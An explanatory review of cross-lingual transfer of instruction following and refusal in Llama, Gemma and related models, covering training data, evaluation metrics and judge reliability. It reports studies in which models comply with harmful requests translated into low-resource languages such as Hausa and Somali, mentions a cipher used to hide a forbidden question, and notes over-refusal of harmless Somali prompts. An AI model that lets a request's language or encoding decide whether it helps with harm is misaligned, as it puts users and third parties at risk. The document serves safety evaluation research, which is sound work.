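# How Instruction Following and Refusal Carry Over to Other Languages in Llama, Gemma and Other Models Trained Mainly on English

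## Background: models trained mainly on English and the behaviour taught afterwards

Meta's Llama and Google DeepMind's Gemma are families of large language models that anyone can download and retrain, which makes them common subjects for research. The early generations learned from mostly English text, and their developers then used far fewer examples to teach them to follow requests and refuse harmful ones. The models nevertheless often reply sensibly to requests in German, Hindi or Swahili. Researchers call it cross-lingual transfer when a behaviour taught in one language also appears in another. Transfer is useful when the behaviour is helpfulness, but there is a safety problem when refusals fail to transfer or when bad behaviour transfers.

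### From predicting text to answering requests

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the developer runs trillions of tokens through the model and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If the text is a question, the model may continue with an answer or with more questions, as on an exam sheet.

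Instruction tuning (also called supervised fine-tuning) trains the base model further on pairs of requests and good answers. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes a set of 27,540 such examples. In one, an annotator asks for a poem to help memorise the first ten chemical elements and supplies the poem. In another, the annotator asks for a brutal roast full of swearing and supplies a polite refusal. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but only errors on the answer count. It therefore learns both to comply and to refuse by imitating sample answers.

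Preference training comes next. Annotators write a request, look at two answers from the model and pick the better one. Meta collected about 1.4 million of these comparisons for Llama 2 and used them to train a reward model, a second network that gives a score r(x, y) to an answer y for a request x. For each comparison between a chosen answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r, training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

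where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the chosen answer already scores two points higher, the loss is about 0.13; if it scores two points lower, the loss is about 2.13, and the parameters move accordingly. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. It then sampled several answers to each request, kept the one with the highest score and trained the chat model on it, later adding a reinforcement learning algorithm on top. The whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A newer alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on the chosen and rejected answers directly and needs no reward model of its own.

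Adjusting every parameter of a large model is expensive, so many experimenters use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. Most parameters sit in large matrices. LoRA freezes each such matrix W and learns only a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

Here B has r columns and A has r rows, where r is small. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16.8 million numbers; with r = 8, B and A together hold 65,536, or 0.4% of that. A correction of this form can change the model only in a limited number of directions, so a result obtained with LoRA may not hold for full tuning.

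### One German request, three questions

Suppose a user types "Schreib eine E-Mail im Namen einer Bank, die nach Passwörtern fragt" ("Write an email in a bank's name that asks for passwords"). A tuned model might write the email in English, write it in German, or refuse, ideally with something like "Dabei kann ich nicht helfen" ("I can't help with that").

Whether a model "works in German" depends on three things: whether it answers in the right language, whether the answer is good, and whether it refuses what it would refuse in English. A model can do well on one and badly on another. If it is asked in German for a fraudulent email and replies "I can't help with that" in English, it has made the right decision in the wrong language. If it writes the email in broken German, it has made the wrong decision, though the email may be too poor to be of much use for fraud. If it refuses a harmless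 German question about online banking that it answers in English, it has also failed to carry its behaviour over, because it refuses too much.

Testing whether refusal carries over to another language always requires making the same request in English for comparison. If a model writes a phishing email in both languages, that isn't a failure of transfer, because the model didn't refuse in English either.

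### How much English, and in which models

Touvron and colleagues at Meta ran a language-identification tool over Llama 2's pretraining corpus of 2 trillion tokens and classed 89.70% as English. The tool could not identify the language of another 8.38%, partly because some of it was programming code. German came next with 0.17%, followed by French (0.16%), Swedish (0.15%), and Chinese, Spanish and Russian (0.13% each). The 26 named languages other than English add up to about 1.9%. Arabic, Hindi and Turkish each fall below 0.005%, the cut-off for the published table. Meta warned that the model "may not be suitable for use in other languages" and said it had tested only in English.

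Meta's instructions to the annotators who wrote adversarial prompts for Llama 2-Chat listed non-English languages among the styles of attack to try. The model's safety data may therefore contain some refusals of non-English requests, so a German refusal from it is weak evidence of transfer from English. Researchers can avoid this problem by starting from the base model and controlling the tuning data themselves.

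For the first Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Meta (2024) reported a corpus of over 15 trillion tokens, of which over 5% was non-English text in more than 30 languages. Meta did not expect the models to perform as well in those languages as in English. The rest of the corpus was not all English prose, since it also included a good deal of code. The non-English text amounts to at least 750 billion tokens. The 1.9% in Llama 2 comes to roughly 38 billion, if documents in all languages are about equally long. The non-English share therefore rose by a factor of two or three while the amount rose about twentyfold, and the amount may well matter more for learning a language.

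Google DeepMind was less specific about the training data for its first Gemma models, which have 2 and 7 billion parameters. *Gemma* (2024) describes 3 and 6 trillion tokens of "primarily-English data" without giving a percentage, and adds that the models were not trained for state-of-the-art multilingual performance. It does state that the instruction-tuning examples and the labelled preferences used to train the reward model were English-only. The released Gemma chat models are therefore a cleaner test of transfer than Llama 2-Chat.

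Google's description of Gemma's pretraining data as "primarily-English" is vague, but it is a better guide than an outside estimate that seems to contradict it. A tokenizer, the fixed table used to split text into tokens, reflects the text it was built from. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) uses Gemma's tokenizer to estimate that this text was 45.7% English and 28.4% non-English. But Google took the tokenizer from Gemini, its larger and more multilingual family, so the estimate probably describes the sample behind Gemini's tokenizer and is weak evidence about Gemma's own pretraining data.

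Later generations moved away from this pattern. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which reports on the Llama 3.1 models of July 2024, gives a pretraining mix of roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual tokens. Text in other languages was still a small share, but Meta presents the 3.1 models as multilingual and able to answer questions in at least eight languages, whereas it says it intended the first 8B and 70B Llama 3 models for use in English. When Llama 3.1 refuses a request in one of those eight languages, the refusal may therefore come from training in that language.

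Gemma 2 is harder to classify as a model trained mainly on English. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) compares base models of both generations on multilingual tests. The largest Gemma 2 model, with 27 billion parameters, scored 68.0 on grade-school mathematics problems in several languages, against 74.3 for the Gemma 3 model of the same size. On a multilingual knowledge exam, the scores were 69.4 and 75.7. The smallest Gemma 2 model scored only 18.7 on the mathematics problems. Evidently the larger Gemma 2 models already performed well outside English, and size made more difference than generation. However, test scores do not show how much of the training corpus was English.

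Google DeepMind changed its description with Gemma 4, and the model card for *Gemma 4 31B* now states that the pretraining data covers over 140 languages and that the model supports more than 35 without further tuning. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes the pretraining as similar to that of Gemma 3. On MMMLU, a multilingual multiple-choice exam, the 31-billion-parameter model scored 88.4, compared with 70.7 for the largest Gemma 3. Most of that gain may be unrelated to language, because Gemma 4 wrote out its reasoning before answering and Gemma 3 did not. The score on a harder exam in English rose by almost the same amount, from 67.6 to 85.2.

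| Model | Language make-up of pretraining text, as reported by the developer | Languages the developer had in view | Does "English-centric" fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (2023) | 89.7% English, about 1.9% in 26 other named languages | English | Yes |
| Gemma 2B and 7B (2024) | "Primarily-English", no percentage | English; no multilingual target | Yes |
| Llama 3 8B and 70B (April 2024) | Over 5% non-English, more than 30 languages | English | Yes |
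| Llama 3.1 (July 2024) | 8% multilingual tokens | At least eight | By share of text, but not by purpose |
| Gemma 4 (2026) | Over 140 languages, no percentage | More than 35 | Not on Google's description |

English may still be the largest part of Gemma 4's corpus, because the number of languages in a corpus doesn't show how much of the text is in each one. Findings from Llama 2 or the first Gemma should not be applied to Gemma 4 until someone repeats the experiment on it.

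### Where the other languages come from

Corpora that their makers regard as English also contain other languages. In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) ran a language classifier over six corpora commonly used to train "English" models and found between 300,000 and 406 million tokens of non-English text in each. Text from web crawls contained the most, including one corpus whose makers had already removed text that a classifier identified as non-English. Because the classifier also mislabels some English as foreign, they checked 200 flagged lines from each corpus by hand. Most were in fact non-English. Some mixed two languages, and a few paired an English sentence or word with its translation. Such pairs could plausibly help a model connect the languages, though the study did not test this.

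They then measured how well older English models performed in about 50 languages. For RoBERTa, a 2019 model whose training text was 0.78% non-English, the amount of text in a language correlated with the model's accuracy at labelling parts of speech in that language (Spearman correlations of 0.59 and 0.67 for the two sizes). Grammatical similarity to English was a weaker predictor of accuracy. For another model, T5, the correlation with the amount of text was only 0.13. They attribute this largely to T5's tokenizer, which replaces many unfamiliar characters with a blank placeholder. Llama 2 and Gemma preserve unfamiliar characters by breaking them into bytes, so in this respect they should behave more like RoBERTa.

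This is good evidence that small amounts of a language in pretraining are correlated with ability in it, and weaker evidence that they cause the ability. Settling the question would require retraining the same models on text verified to be purely English, which Blevins and Zettlemoyer consider close to infeasible at this scale. Labelling nouns and verbs is also a very different task from writing a letter in German. Blevins and Zettlemoyer object to the common description of such transfer as "zero-shot", since the model had already seen the language in pretraining. Research on tuning uses the term more narrowly, to mean that the *tuning* data held no examples in the language. A Llama 2 model that follows German requests after English-only tuning is zero-shot in that sense, even though its pretraining data included perhaps 3 billion tokens of German.

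### The superficial alignment hypothesis

If a base model can already write German, tuning may only need to get it to answer requests. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes the general idea as the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which style or format to use with people.

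"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes a 65-billion-parameter model of the first Llama generation, tuned on 1,000 carefully chosen examples with no preference training. Human raters compared its answers to 300 test prompts with those of other systems. They tended to prefer it to the same base model tuned on 52,000 examples, and in 43% of cases they judged its answer equal to or better than GPT-4's. In a manual check of 50 answers, 44 met the prompt's requirements.

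Refusal was less reliable. Only 13 of the 1,000 training examples dealt with toxic or malicious requests. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it was more likely to give an unsafe answer when the intent was implicit. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that a handful of examples is more effective for teaching a model to answer than for teaching it when to decline.

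Later work has been more reserved about the hypothesis. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) points out that success with few examples, or with prompts alone, shows only that superficial methods work to a certain degree, not how much of ordinary tuning is superficial. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that the hypothesis does not define "knowledge", "capabilities" and "format" precisely, so supporters can cite quite different findings (few examples, few changed parameters, no training at all) and critics can exploit the same looseness.

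The hypothesis makes a testable prediction about other languages. If tuning mostly selects among existing abilities, English examples should be enough to make a model follow German requests, perhaps with the help of a few examples in other languages, and failures should occur mostly in languages that were scarce in pretraining. Its prediction for refusal is much less clear. A model could have learned to decline politely, which looks like a format, without being able to recognise that a request in Swahili is dangerous, which looks more like knowledge.

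## Measuring behaviour in another language

Checking the language, quality and safety of thousands of answers in a dozen languages by hand is expensive, so most experiments use a classifier or a second language model as a judge. Testers need these tools most outside English, but the tools tend to be less reliable there.

### Which language the answer is in

Answer-language agreement is the share of answers that are in the language of the request:

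$$\text{answer-language agreement} = \frac{\text{answers in the language of the request}}{\text{all answers}}$$

In *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots*, Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich (2023) measured how often models replied in the language of the prompt. They used OpenLID, a small classifier that labels a text with its most likely language, to compare versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Falcon that they had tuned on different mixtures of languages. OpenLID sometimes makes mistakes, so small differences between scores near 100% mean little.

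Giving each answer a single language label works badly when answers mix languages or when two languages look alike. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how government AI safety institutes and similar bodies, led by Singapore's, tested Gemma 2 27B and Mistral Large in ten languages. Given Cantonese prompts, one model answered 50% of them fully in English, 42% fully in Mandarin and 7% in a mixture of Cantonese and Mandarin. For the other model the shares were 3%, 43% and 42%. The institutes anonymised their results, so it is unclear which figures belong to Gemma. A Cantonese speaker can easily tell written Cantonese from written Mandarin, but an identifier that labels both as "Chinese" would count most of these answers as correct. Answers to Malay prompts sometimes drifted into Indonesian.

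Answers can also pass language identification without being useful. When Kew and colleagues read Llama 2's answers in Greek, Hindi and Icelandic, the text looked convincing at first and satisfied OpenLID but was mostly nonsense. Dahir (2026), in *SomaliBench Eval*, measured the same problem in Somali, his native language. He gave four released chat models 50 harmless Somali prompts and labelled the answers himself. Llama 3.1 8B answered mainly in Somali 90% of the time, but only 6% of its answers were on topic and 2% were helpful. For Gemma 2 9B, 92% were mainly in Somali, 62% on topic and 32% helpful. The two models would score about the same on answer-language agreement. Dahir ran compressed copies of both, and compression may have damaged their Somali more than their English, so the full models could do better.

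The meaning of "low-resource" varies between these experiments. Kew and colleagues group languages by the amount of each in Llama 2's pretraining data. Languages in the high-resource group have an estimated 2.2 to 3.4 billion tokens each, those in the medium group have 0.2 to 1.8 billion, and Greek, Hindi and Icelandic have a small, unknown amount. Other researchers group languages by how much text and how many tools exist for them anywhere. By that measure Turkish is high-resource, although Llama 2's pretraining data contained very little of it.

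### How good the answer is

Kew and colleagues took 300 English prompts from AlpacaEval, a collection of open-ended requests, and had GPT-3.5 translate them. GPT-3.5 then graded the tuned models' answers for helpfulness on a six-point scale. Because GPT-3.5 sometimes misses that an answer is in the wrong language, they replaced its grade with a 1, the lowest score, whenever the language identifier OpenLID detected a mismatch.

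Giving answers in the wrong language a score of 1 is sensible, but the average then mixes two kinds of failure. If a model answers half of its German prompts in English, scoring 1, and the other half in very good German, scoring 5, its mean is 3. A model that always answers in mediocre German also gets 3. The first model needs training in which language to use and the second needs more training in German, so a helpfulness score of this kind should always appear next to the language agreement figure.

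In another of their tasks, the model had to rewrite a complicated sentence in simpler words, and here the same team multiplied the score by agreement. The usual measure for this task is SARI, which compares the words a model kept, added and deleted with those in a human simplification. The weighted version is

$$\text{weighted SARI} = \text{SARI} \times \text{answer-language agreement}$$

so a score of 40 at 50% agreement becomes 20. In one example the instruction was in English and the sentence was German, "Sie gelten als eiskalte Fress-Maschinen" (roughly "They are considered ice-cold eating machines"). The model produced a passable simplification in English. Such an answer shares hardly any words with the German reference, so it already lowers SARI before the multiplication lowers the score again. Weighted SARI is therefore a harsh measure, better suited to ranking models than to estimating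 how much quality a user loses.

A different approach is to grade each quality separately. *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models* (Chirkova and Nikoulina, 2024) grades answers from 0 to 2 on six criteria: helpfulness, correct language, fluency, factual accuracy, logical coherence and harmlessness. GPT-3.5 graded answers to 113 prompts, and native or fluent speakers graded answers to 30 of these in English, French, Portuguese and Russian. One of the models was Llama 2 13B tuned on 15,000 English examples. Outside English, the human graders gave it 1.87 for correct language and 1.81 for fluency, but only 1.46 for factual accuracy, compared with 1.80 in English. The model usually wrote acceptably in the other languages but made more factual errors than in English, a pattern that can't be seen from its overall helpfulness grade of 1.35.

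Averages also depend on the choice of prompts. Chirkova and Nikoulina balanced their prompts across 25 kinds of task. Helpfulness outside English fell most on finding rhymes, doing calculations and explaining the rules of American sports. A test set with many questions about baseball would make transfer look worse than one with many questions about writing emails.

The human grades can also be used to check the judge. The table compares the judge's grades with the human grades for three versions of Llama 2 13B, all tuned only on English examples. The last version was tuned on the 1,000 LIMA examples described earlier.

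| Tuning of Llama 2 13B | Helpfulness outside English, human graders | Same, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 examples, all parameters | 1.35 | 1.72 |
| 15,000 examples, LoRA | 1.14 | 1.51 |
| 1,000 LIMA examples, all parameters | 0.94 | 1.52 |

GPT-3.5 overrated all three models, the LIMA model by 0.58 points and the others by 0.37, so the model that people liked least tied with the LoRA version. Chirkova and Nikoulina attribute this to length, since the LIMA model wrote much longer answers and GPT-3.5 is known to favour those. Length may not be the whole explanation, because the judge overrated the same model by only 0.21 in English. Outside English, many of its answers were in the wrong language (human graders gave it 1.27 out of 2 for using the right one), which GPT-3.5 is prone to miss. On fluency the judge was too harsh, giving the first model 1.55 where people gave 1.81, so no single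 correction would fix both grades.

A developer can use cheaper checks to discard bad training runs before paying for a judge. Chirkova and Nikoulina used language identification, the share of words that pass a spell-checker, and a yes-or-no relevance rating from Llama 2 7B Chat. Together these detect made-up words, language mixing and irrelevant answers, but not fluent answers that are false.

Compliance with some instructions can be judged more objectively. Chirkova and Nikoulina added demands to their prompts, such as listing a given number of options, formatting the answer as a web page in HTML, or starting each point with an arrow. A short program could check most of these without knowing the language. The model tuned on 15,000 English examples met the HTML demand in 57% of English cases and 14% of Russian ones, which looks like a failure of transfer. It started points with an arrow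 in only 7% of English cases and 14% of Russian ones, so there was hardly any behaviour to carry over. Some demands had as few as 15 prompts, so a single answer could account for 7%, and only the larger gaps deserve attention. Some demands also don't apply in every language. For example, a model can't be asked to capitalise first letters in Hindi or Arabic script, which have no capitals.

Multiple-choice and classification tests are the easiest to score and the least informative about tuning. XNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the version Kew and colleagues used, the model writes nothing; a program fills each possible label into a template and picks the version to which the model gives the highest probability. Scores in every language stayed the same however many languages the tuning data contained, and tuning brought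 no measurable gain over the base model. The same models' helpfulness in open-ended dialogue changed a great deal. The reading-comprehension test also left the model little choice, since every answer had to continue from the words "Based on the passage, the answer to the question is", written in the prompt's language. Such tests measure a model's knowledge in a language but reveal little about whether it will use that language when responding to a user.

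### Harmful requests have three outcomes

A model can refuse a harmful request, comply with it, or produce something that does neither. The third outcome is rare in English and common in languages the model barely knows. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, therefore sort answers as harmful (on topic, with harmful content), harmless (the model recognises the intent and refuses) or irrelevant (nonsense, or a failure to recognise the instruction). Writing H, R and I for the numbers of harmful answers, refusals and irrelevant answers, their two measures are

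$$\text{harmful rate} = \frac{H}{H+R} \qquad\qquad \text{following rate} = 1-\frac{I}{H+R+I}$$

The harmful rate leaves irrelevant answers out, so it describes what the model does when it has understood the request. The following rate counts a refusal as following, because the model has to understand a request in order to refuse it. Multiplying the two gives harmful answers as a share of all requests, which is the compliance rate:

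$$\text{compliance rate} = \frac{H}{H+R+I} = \text{harmful rate} \times \text{following rate}$$

Shen and colleagues tested an early version of GPT-4 in this way. The results are dated, but they illustrate how the two rates combine. In Hausa, a West African language, the following rate was 76% and the harmful rate was 32%. Of every 100 harmful requests, 24 got an irrelevant answer. The harmful rate covers only the other 76, of which about 24 got a harmful answer and about 52 a refusal. The model therefore complied with about 24% of all the harmful requests, not 32%.

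The two figures are easy to confuse, and the paper's summary seems to contain this mistake. According to the summary, 35% of GPT-4's responses in low-resource languages contained harmful content. In the detailed results, the harmful rate averages 30% across nine such languages, but that rate excludes irrelevant answers. When those are included, about 22% of all responses are harmful.

### How the denominator can reverse a comparison

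The difference matters most when two models differ in how often they respond sensibly at all. Shen and colleagues compared the base version of Llama 2 7B with Meta's chat version in English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French. The base model had an average harmful rate of 77.4% and the chat model 35.6%, which suggests that Meta's tuning more than halved the danger. But the following rate rose from 33.0% to 90.8%. Multiplying the averages out gives roughly this for every 100 harmful requests:

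| Model | Harmful answers | Refusals | Irrelevant answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 26 | 7 | 67 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 32 | 58 | 9 |

The chat model gave more harmful answers per hundred requests than the base model, and eight times as many refusals. Tuning turned most of the irrelevant text into refusals and some of it into compliance. These figures are approximate because they come from multiplying two averages, which is not the same as averaging the product for each language. Shen and colleagues report a fall of 44.8 points in the harmful rate, but 77.4 minus 35.6 is 41.8. Their figure would fit a starting value of 80.4%, but the base model would then still give about 27 harmful answers per hundred requests, fewer than the chat model.

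The same thing happens between languages. Dahir's main test put 100 harmful requests to each model in English and in Somali. Aya-23-8B, a model that Cohere built for 23 languages (Somali isn't one of them), refused 83 of the English requests and complied with 17. In Somali it refused 5, complied with 4 and gave an unclear answer to 91. There are at least three ways to report this:

| Measure for Aya-23-8B | English | Somali |
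|---|---|---|
| Requests not refused, out of all | 17% | 95% |
| Harmful rate (unclear answers left out) | 17% | 44% |
| Compliance rate (out of all requests) | 17% | 4% |

The model is far more dangerous in Somali by the first two measures but safer by the third. The 44% is based on only nine answers, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 73%. The harmful rate becomes unstable in the languages where the model is weakest.

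The harmful rate comes closest to measuring transfer, provided the model understands most requests. Estimating how much harmful text users could obtain requires the compliance rate. Testers should report either rate with the number of irrelevant answers. A count of non-refusals alone is the worst choice because it treats gibberish as assistance.

An answer marked "complied" may still be of little use. Dahir re-examined the 30 Somali answers with this label from all four models. Only nine were coherent passages, all from Gemma 2. The rest included short assertions, computer code mixed with several languages, and broken or repetitive Somali. None of the measures above shows how much an answer would help someone do harm.

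Refusals of harmful requests should also be compared with refusals of harmless ones. Aya refused 17 of 50 harmless Somali prompts but only 5 in 100 harmful ones. A different person or model labelled each set, and Dahir added the harmless prompts after the main test, so the comparison is rough. Still, it gives no reason to think that Aya refused those few harmful prompts because they were harmful.

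The joint testing exercise used another measure, the acceptability rate, or the share of answers that are safe and relevant. An answer can be acceptable without being a refusal, for instance when the model responds to a question about pirated software by suggesting free alternatives. In French, more than 80% of the answers that were not refusals were acceptable for both models on every set of prompts. A low refusal rate therefore doesn't prove that a model is unsafe. But the annotators found relevance hard to enforce. Many Telugu answers were labelled "harmless" because they had nothing to do with the prompt, and one French answer was acceptable only because the model had failed to decode a cipher that hid the forbidden question. The acceptability rate can therefore raise a model's score for incompetence, a problem that the separate category for irrelevant answers avoids.

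Having every request in both languages allows a prompt-by-prompt comparison. Dahir counted 82 requests that Aya refused only in English and 4 that it refused only in Somali. If language made no difference, the two numbers should be about equal. Aya's refusal rate was 78 percentage points higher in English, with a 95% interval from 68 to 87. Pairing removes the risk that one language had easier prompts, but only if the translations ask for the same thing.

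### What translation changes

Translated prompts often differ in meaning from the English originals. One English prompt in the joint exercise was a request to forge someone's handwriting. The Malay version used "menyalin", which means "copy", so the request sounded more innocent. If the model refuses in English and helps in Malay, the translation may have caused the difference. Another Malay prompt was a request to translate the English word "Hello" into Spanish, but the word had been changed to "Helo", and the model declined on the ground that this was not an English word. That would count as a refusal even though it had nothing to do with safety.

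Some correct translations still change the request. The Cantonese annotator judged answers for speakers living in Canada, where the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* has expired, so a request to copy the poem, written to test copyright violation, was legal. The Telugu prompts were translated from Japanese into English and then into Telugu, so any error in the English carried over to the Telugu. The Farsi prompts were in formal language, though native speakers may well chat with a model informally.

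Machine translation causes milder problems in tests of helpfulness. Kew and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's translations were decent overall, but the model translated "bullet points" word for word into Hindi and tended to use formal and masculine forms in languages that have them.

Shen and colleagues used a mid-sized translation model, NLLB-1.3B, to translate English prompts into Hausa or Igbo and the answers back into English for GPT-4 to classify. A garbled prompt can produce an irrelevant answer even when the tested model isn't at fault. A garbled back-translation can make a usable harmful answer look like nonsense, or hide the word that made an answer a refusal. Their instruction-following rates in low-resource languages may therefore partly reflect NLLB's translation quality. Translation need not distort results much in languages that the translator handles well. When Kew and colleagues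 had GPT-3.5 grade the same answers directly and in English translation, the average scores barely differed, though direct grading gave slightly higher scores for languages in non-Latin scripts.

A native speaker who checks each prompt, as Dahir did for Somali, removes most of these errors, but the models may still be more familiar with the English wording. Dahir's English prompts come from AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used public collections of harmful requests. Developers may have trained models on these prompts or close paraphrases, while the Somali versions almost certainly never appeared in training. This familiarity could explain part of any gap between the languages. Testing the models on new English prompts, written for the test and never published, would show how large that part is.

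### How far model judges agree with native speakers

In the joint exercise, a third model judged every answer, and native speakers then reviewed its verdicts. The reviewers disagreed with the model most often in Japanese (18.9% of cases), followed by Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). In the other four languages, including English and Kiswahili, they disagreed in no more than 5% of cases. The amount of text available in a language evidently doesn't predict how well a model will judge answers in it, since Japanese has far more text than Kiswahili. Some of the variation probably arose because some reviewers were stricter than others.

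An overall error rate hides which errors the judge makes. The Japanese team published full counts for 400 answers from each model:

| Japanese answers, 400 per model | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to human annotators | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, marked unacceptable by the judge | 41 | 11 |
| Refusals according to human annotators | 152 | 224 |
| Of these, recognised as refusals by the judge | 67 | 150 |

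On acceptability the judge agreed with the annotators in 90% of cases for Model 1 and 95% for Model 2. Yet it missed 40 of the 81 unacceptable answers from Model 1 and 19 of the 30 from Model 2. Since most answers were acceptable, a judge that approved everything would have scored 80% and 92.5%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement p_o with the agreement p_e that two raters would reach by chance if each kept the same overall proportions:

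$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The Japanese counts give a kappa of about 0.62 for Model 1 and 0.52 for Model 2, even though Model 2 has the higher raw agreement.

All the judge's mistakes on acceptability were unacceptable answers that it accepted; it never rejected an answer that the annotators accepted. It can therefore help find some of the bad answers, but it underestimates their share, marking 10% of Model 1's answers unacceptable when the annotators marked 20%. The annotators could also see the judge's verdicts and the name of the model, which may have made them more likely to agree with the judge. Blind annotation might have revealed false alarms or more misses.

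Across languages, disagreement most often arose when an answer opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. The judge often treated the warning as sufficient. In Farsi, the judge detected a refusal only if it came at the beginning, but answers tended to explain first and decline later, possibly because a blunt refusal is impolite. A judge that relies on an English-style opening will undercount refusals in such a language, and a tester could wrongly conclude that refusal behaviour had failed to carry over.

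Dahir used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and checked its labels on a sample of 80 English and Somali answers. The judge had labelled 74 of them, and all 74 labels matched his own, for a kappa of 1.00. He treats this result cautiously because he had translated the prompts himself, he was not blind to the judge's labels, and most of the answers were either stock refusals or obvious gibberish. The sample contained only six answers in which a model complied. A judge that mislabelled more than a third of such answers would still label all six correctly about one time in twenty. The agreement is good evidence that the judge can tell a refusal from gibberish, but weak evidence that it can correctly label the half-compliant answers that caused most of the trouble in the joint exercise.

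Safety training can also make the judge decline to classify answers. Claude declined 34 of Dahir's 800 answers, 22 of them Somali, and he had to label all 34 by hand. Dropping such cases would bias the result if a judge declines more often when an answer is harmful.

Native speakers don't always agree either. Four Korean reviewers differed on several answers, and one reviewer sometimes reversed a verdict on a second reading. A French and an English annotator gave opposite verdicts on similar answers because only one of them thought the instructions were detailed enough to act on. Vij and colleagues nevertheless attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote. Many languages had few annotators, and Telugu and Farsi had only one each, so nobody could measure disagreement between annotators in those two languages.

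A tester can still use a cheap automated judge if native speakers label a random sample of its verdicts for each model in each language. The tester can then estimate what share of harmful answers the judge misses and correct the totals. The sample must include enough harmful answers to estimate that share, and six are too few. A correction estimated in English will not work for Japanese, and the correction for Model 1 would have been wrong for Model 2.

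## Instruction tuning on English alone

Chirkova and Nikoulina tested on Llama 2 whether English examples alone are enough to teach a model to follow instructions in other languages, as the superficial alignment hypothesis suggests. They found that English examples can be enough, but the model made the factual errors already described. The other main limitation was that success depended on training choices that mattered much less for English.

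### Llama 2 tuned on 15,000 English examples

Chirkova and Nikoulina used three base models, Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and TowerBase 7B, which is Llama 2 7B further pretrained on a balanced mix of ten languages. They tuned the models on either Dolly, a crowdsourced set of 15,000 English examples of tasks such as brainstorming, creative writing and answering questions about a text, or the 1,000 LIMA examples. In the main configuration, they tuned all parameters of the 13B model on Dolly. They then changed one choice at a time, such as the dataset or model size. Each run lasted 1,000 steps with 4,000 tokens per batch, and they did no preference training.

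The table gives the human grades, out of 2, for 30 requests in each language. "Elsewhere" is the average for French, Portuguese and Russian.

| Model and English tuning | Helpfulness, English | Helpfulness, elsewhere | Correct language, elsewhere | Fluency, elsewhere | Factual accuracy, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, Dolly, all parameters | 1.77 | 1.35 | 1.87 | 1.81 | 1.46 |
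| Llama 2 13B, LIMA, all parameters | 1.60 | 0.94 | 1.27 | 1.25 | 1.16 |
| Llama 2 13B, Dolly, LoRA | 1.70 | 1.14 | 1.87 | 1.76 | 1.29 |
| Llama 2 7B, Dolly, all parameters | 1.87 | 1.19 | 1.71 | 1.88 | 1.42 |
| TowerBase 7B, Dolly, all parameters | 1.80 | 1.24 | 1.89 | 1.94 | 1.31 |

Outside English, the main model kept about three quarters of its helpfulness. Chirkova and Nikoulina attribute much of the loss to the drop in factual accuracy. Some answers were also too obvious to be useful, such as the advice in Russian to install a window blind by following the instructions that came with it.

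The LIMA model did far worse, and even its 0.94 overstates its performance, because the graders left answers in the wrong language out of every grade except the one for language. An English answer to a Russian question, for example, doesn't lower the helpfulness average.

With so few requests, small differences in the table could be due to chance. If grades typically vary by about 0.7 points from one answer to the next, the standard error of a difference between two models outside English is at least 0.1. The gap between Dolly and LIMA is much larger than that, but the gap in factual accuracy between Llama 2 7B and TowerBase 7B (1.42 and 1.31) is about the same size.

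Every model also scored at least 1.97 for harmlessness outside English. But the requests were everyday ones, such as writing an email or suggesting a recipe, so the high scores aren't evidence that refusals carry over.

### Why the learning rate matters so much

A model tuned only on English could learn to answer in the language of the request or to always answer in English, since every training example fits both rules equally well. Only pretraining favours the first rule, which is the useful one, because a French passage on the web usually continues in French. Tuning therefore has to teach the model to answer requests without erasing its tendency to continue in the same language.

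How much it erases depends partly on the learning rate η, which sets how far each step moves the parameters θ:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t$$

Here g_t is the direction that raises the error on the current training batch fastest, so subtracting it lowers the error. If η is too small, the model has barely learned to answer by the end of the run. If it is too large, the model fits the training examples closely, including their all being in English.

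Chirkova and Nikoulina tried three learning rates for each configuration. When they tuned all parameters on Dolly, a rate of 1e-5 worked in all four languages. At 1e-6 the answers were less relevant in some languages, a sign of undertraining. At 1e-4 the model more often answered in the wrong language, and fewer of its words passed the spell-checker because it mixed languages within an answer. LoRA worked best at 1e-4, probably because it changes far fewer parameters and so tolerates a higher rate.

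They chose among the rates using the automatic checks described earlier, run in all four languages. Although the tuning data was entirely English, results in the other languages therefore influenced the choice of model. A developer who looks only at English results could easily pick a worse model, since the LIMA model scored 1.60 for helpfulness in English, not far behind the main model. The experiment shows what English-only data can achieve when someone checks other languages during development, which still casts doubt on the claim that a second tuning language is necessary.

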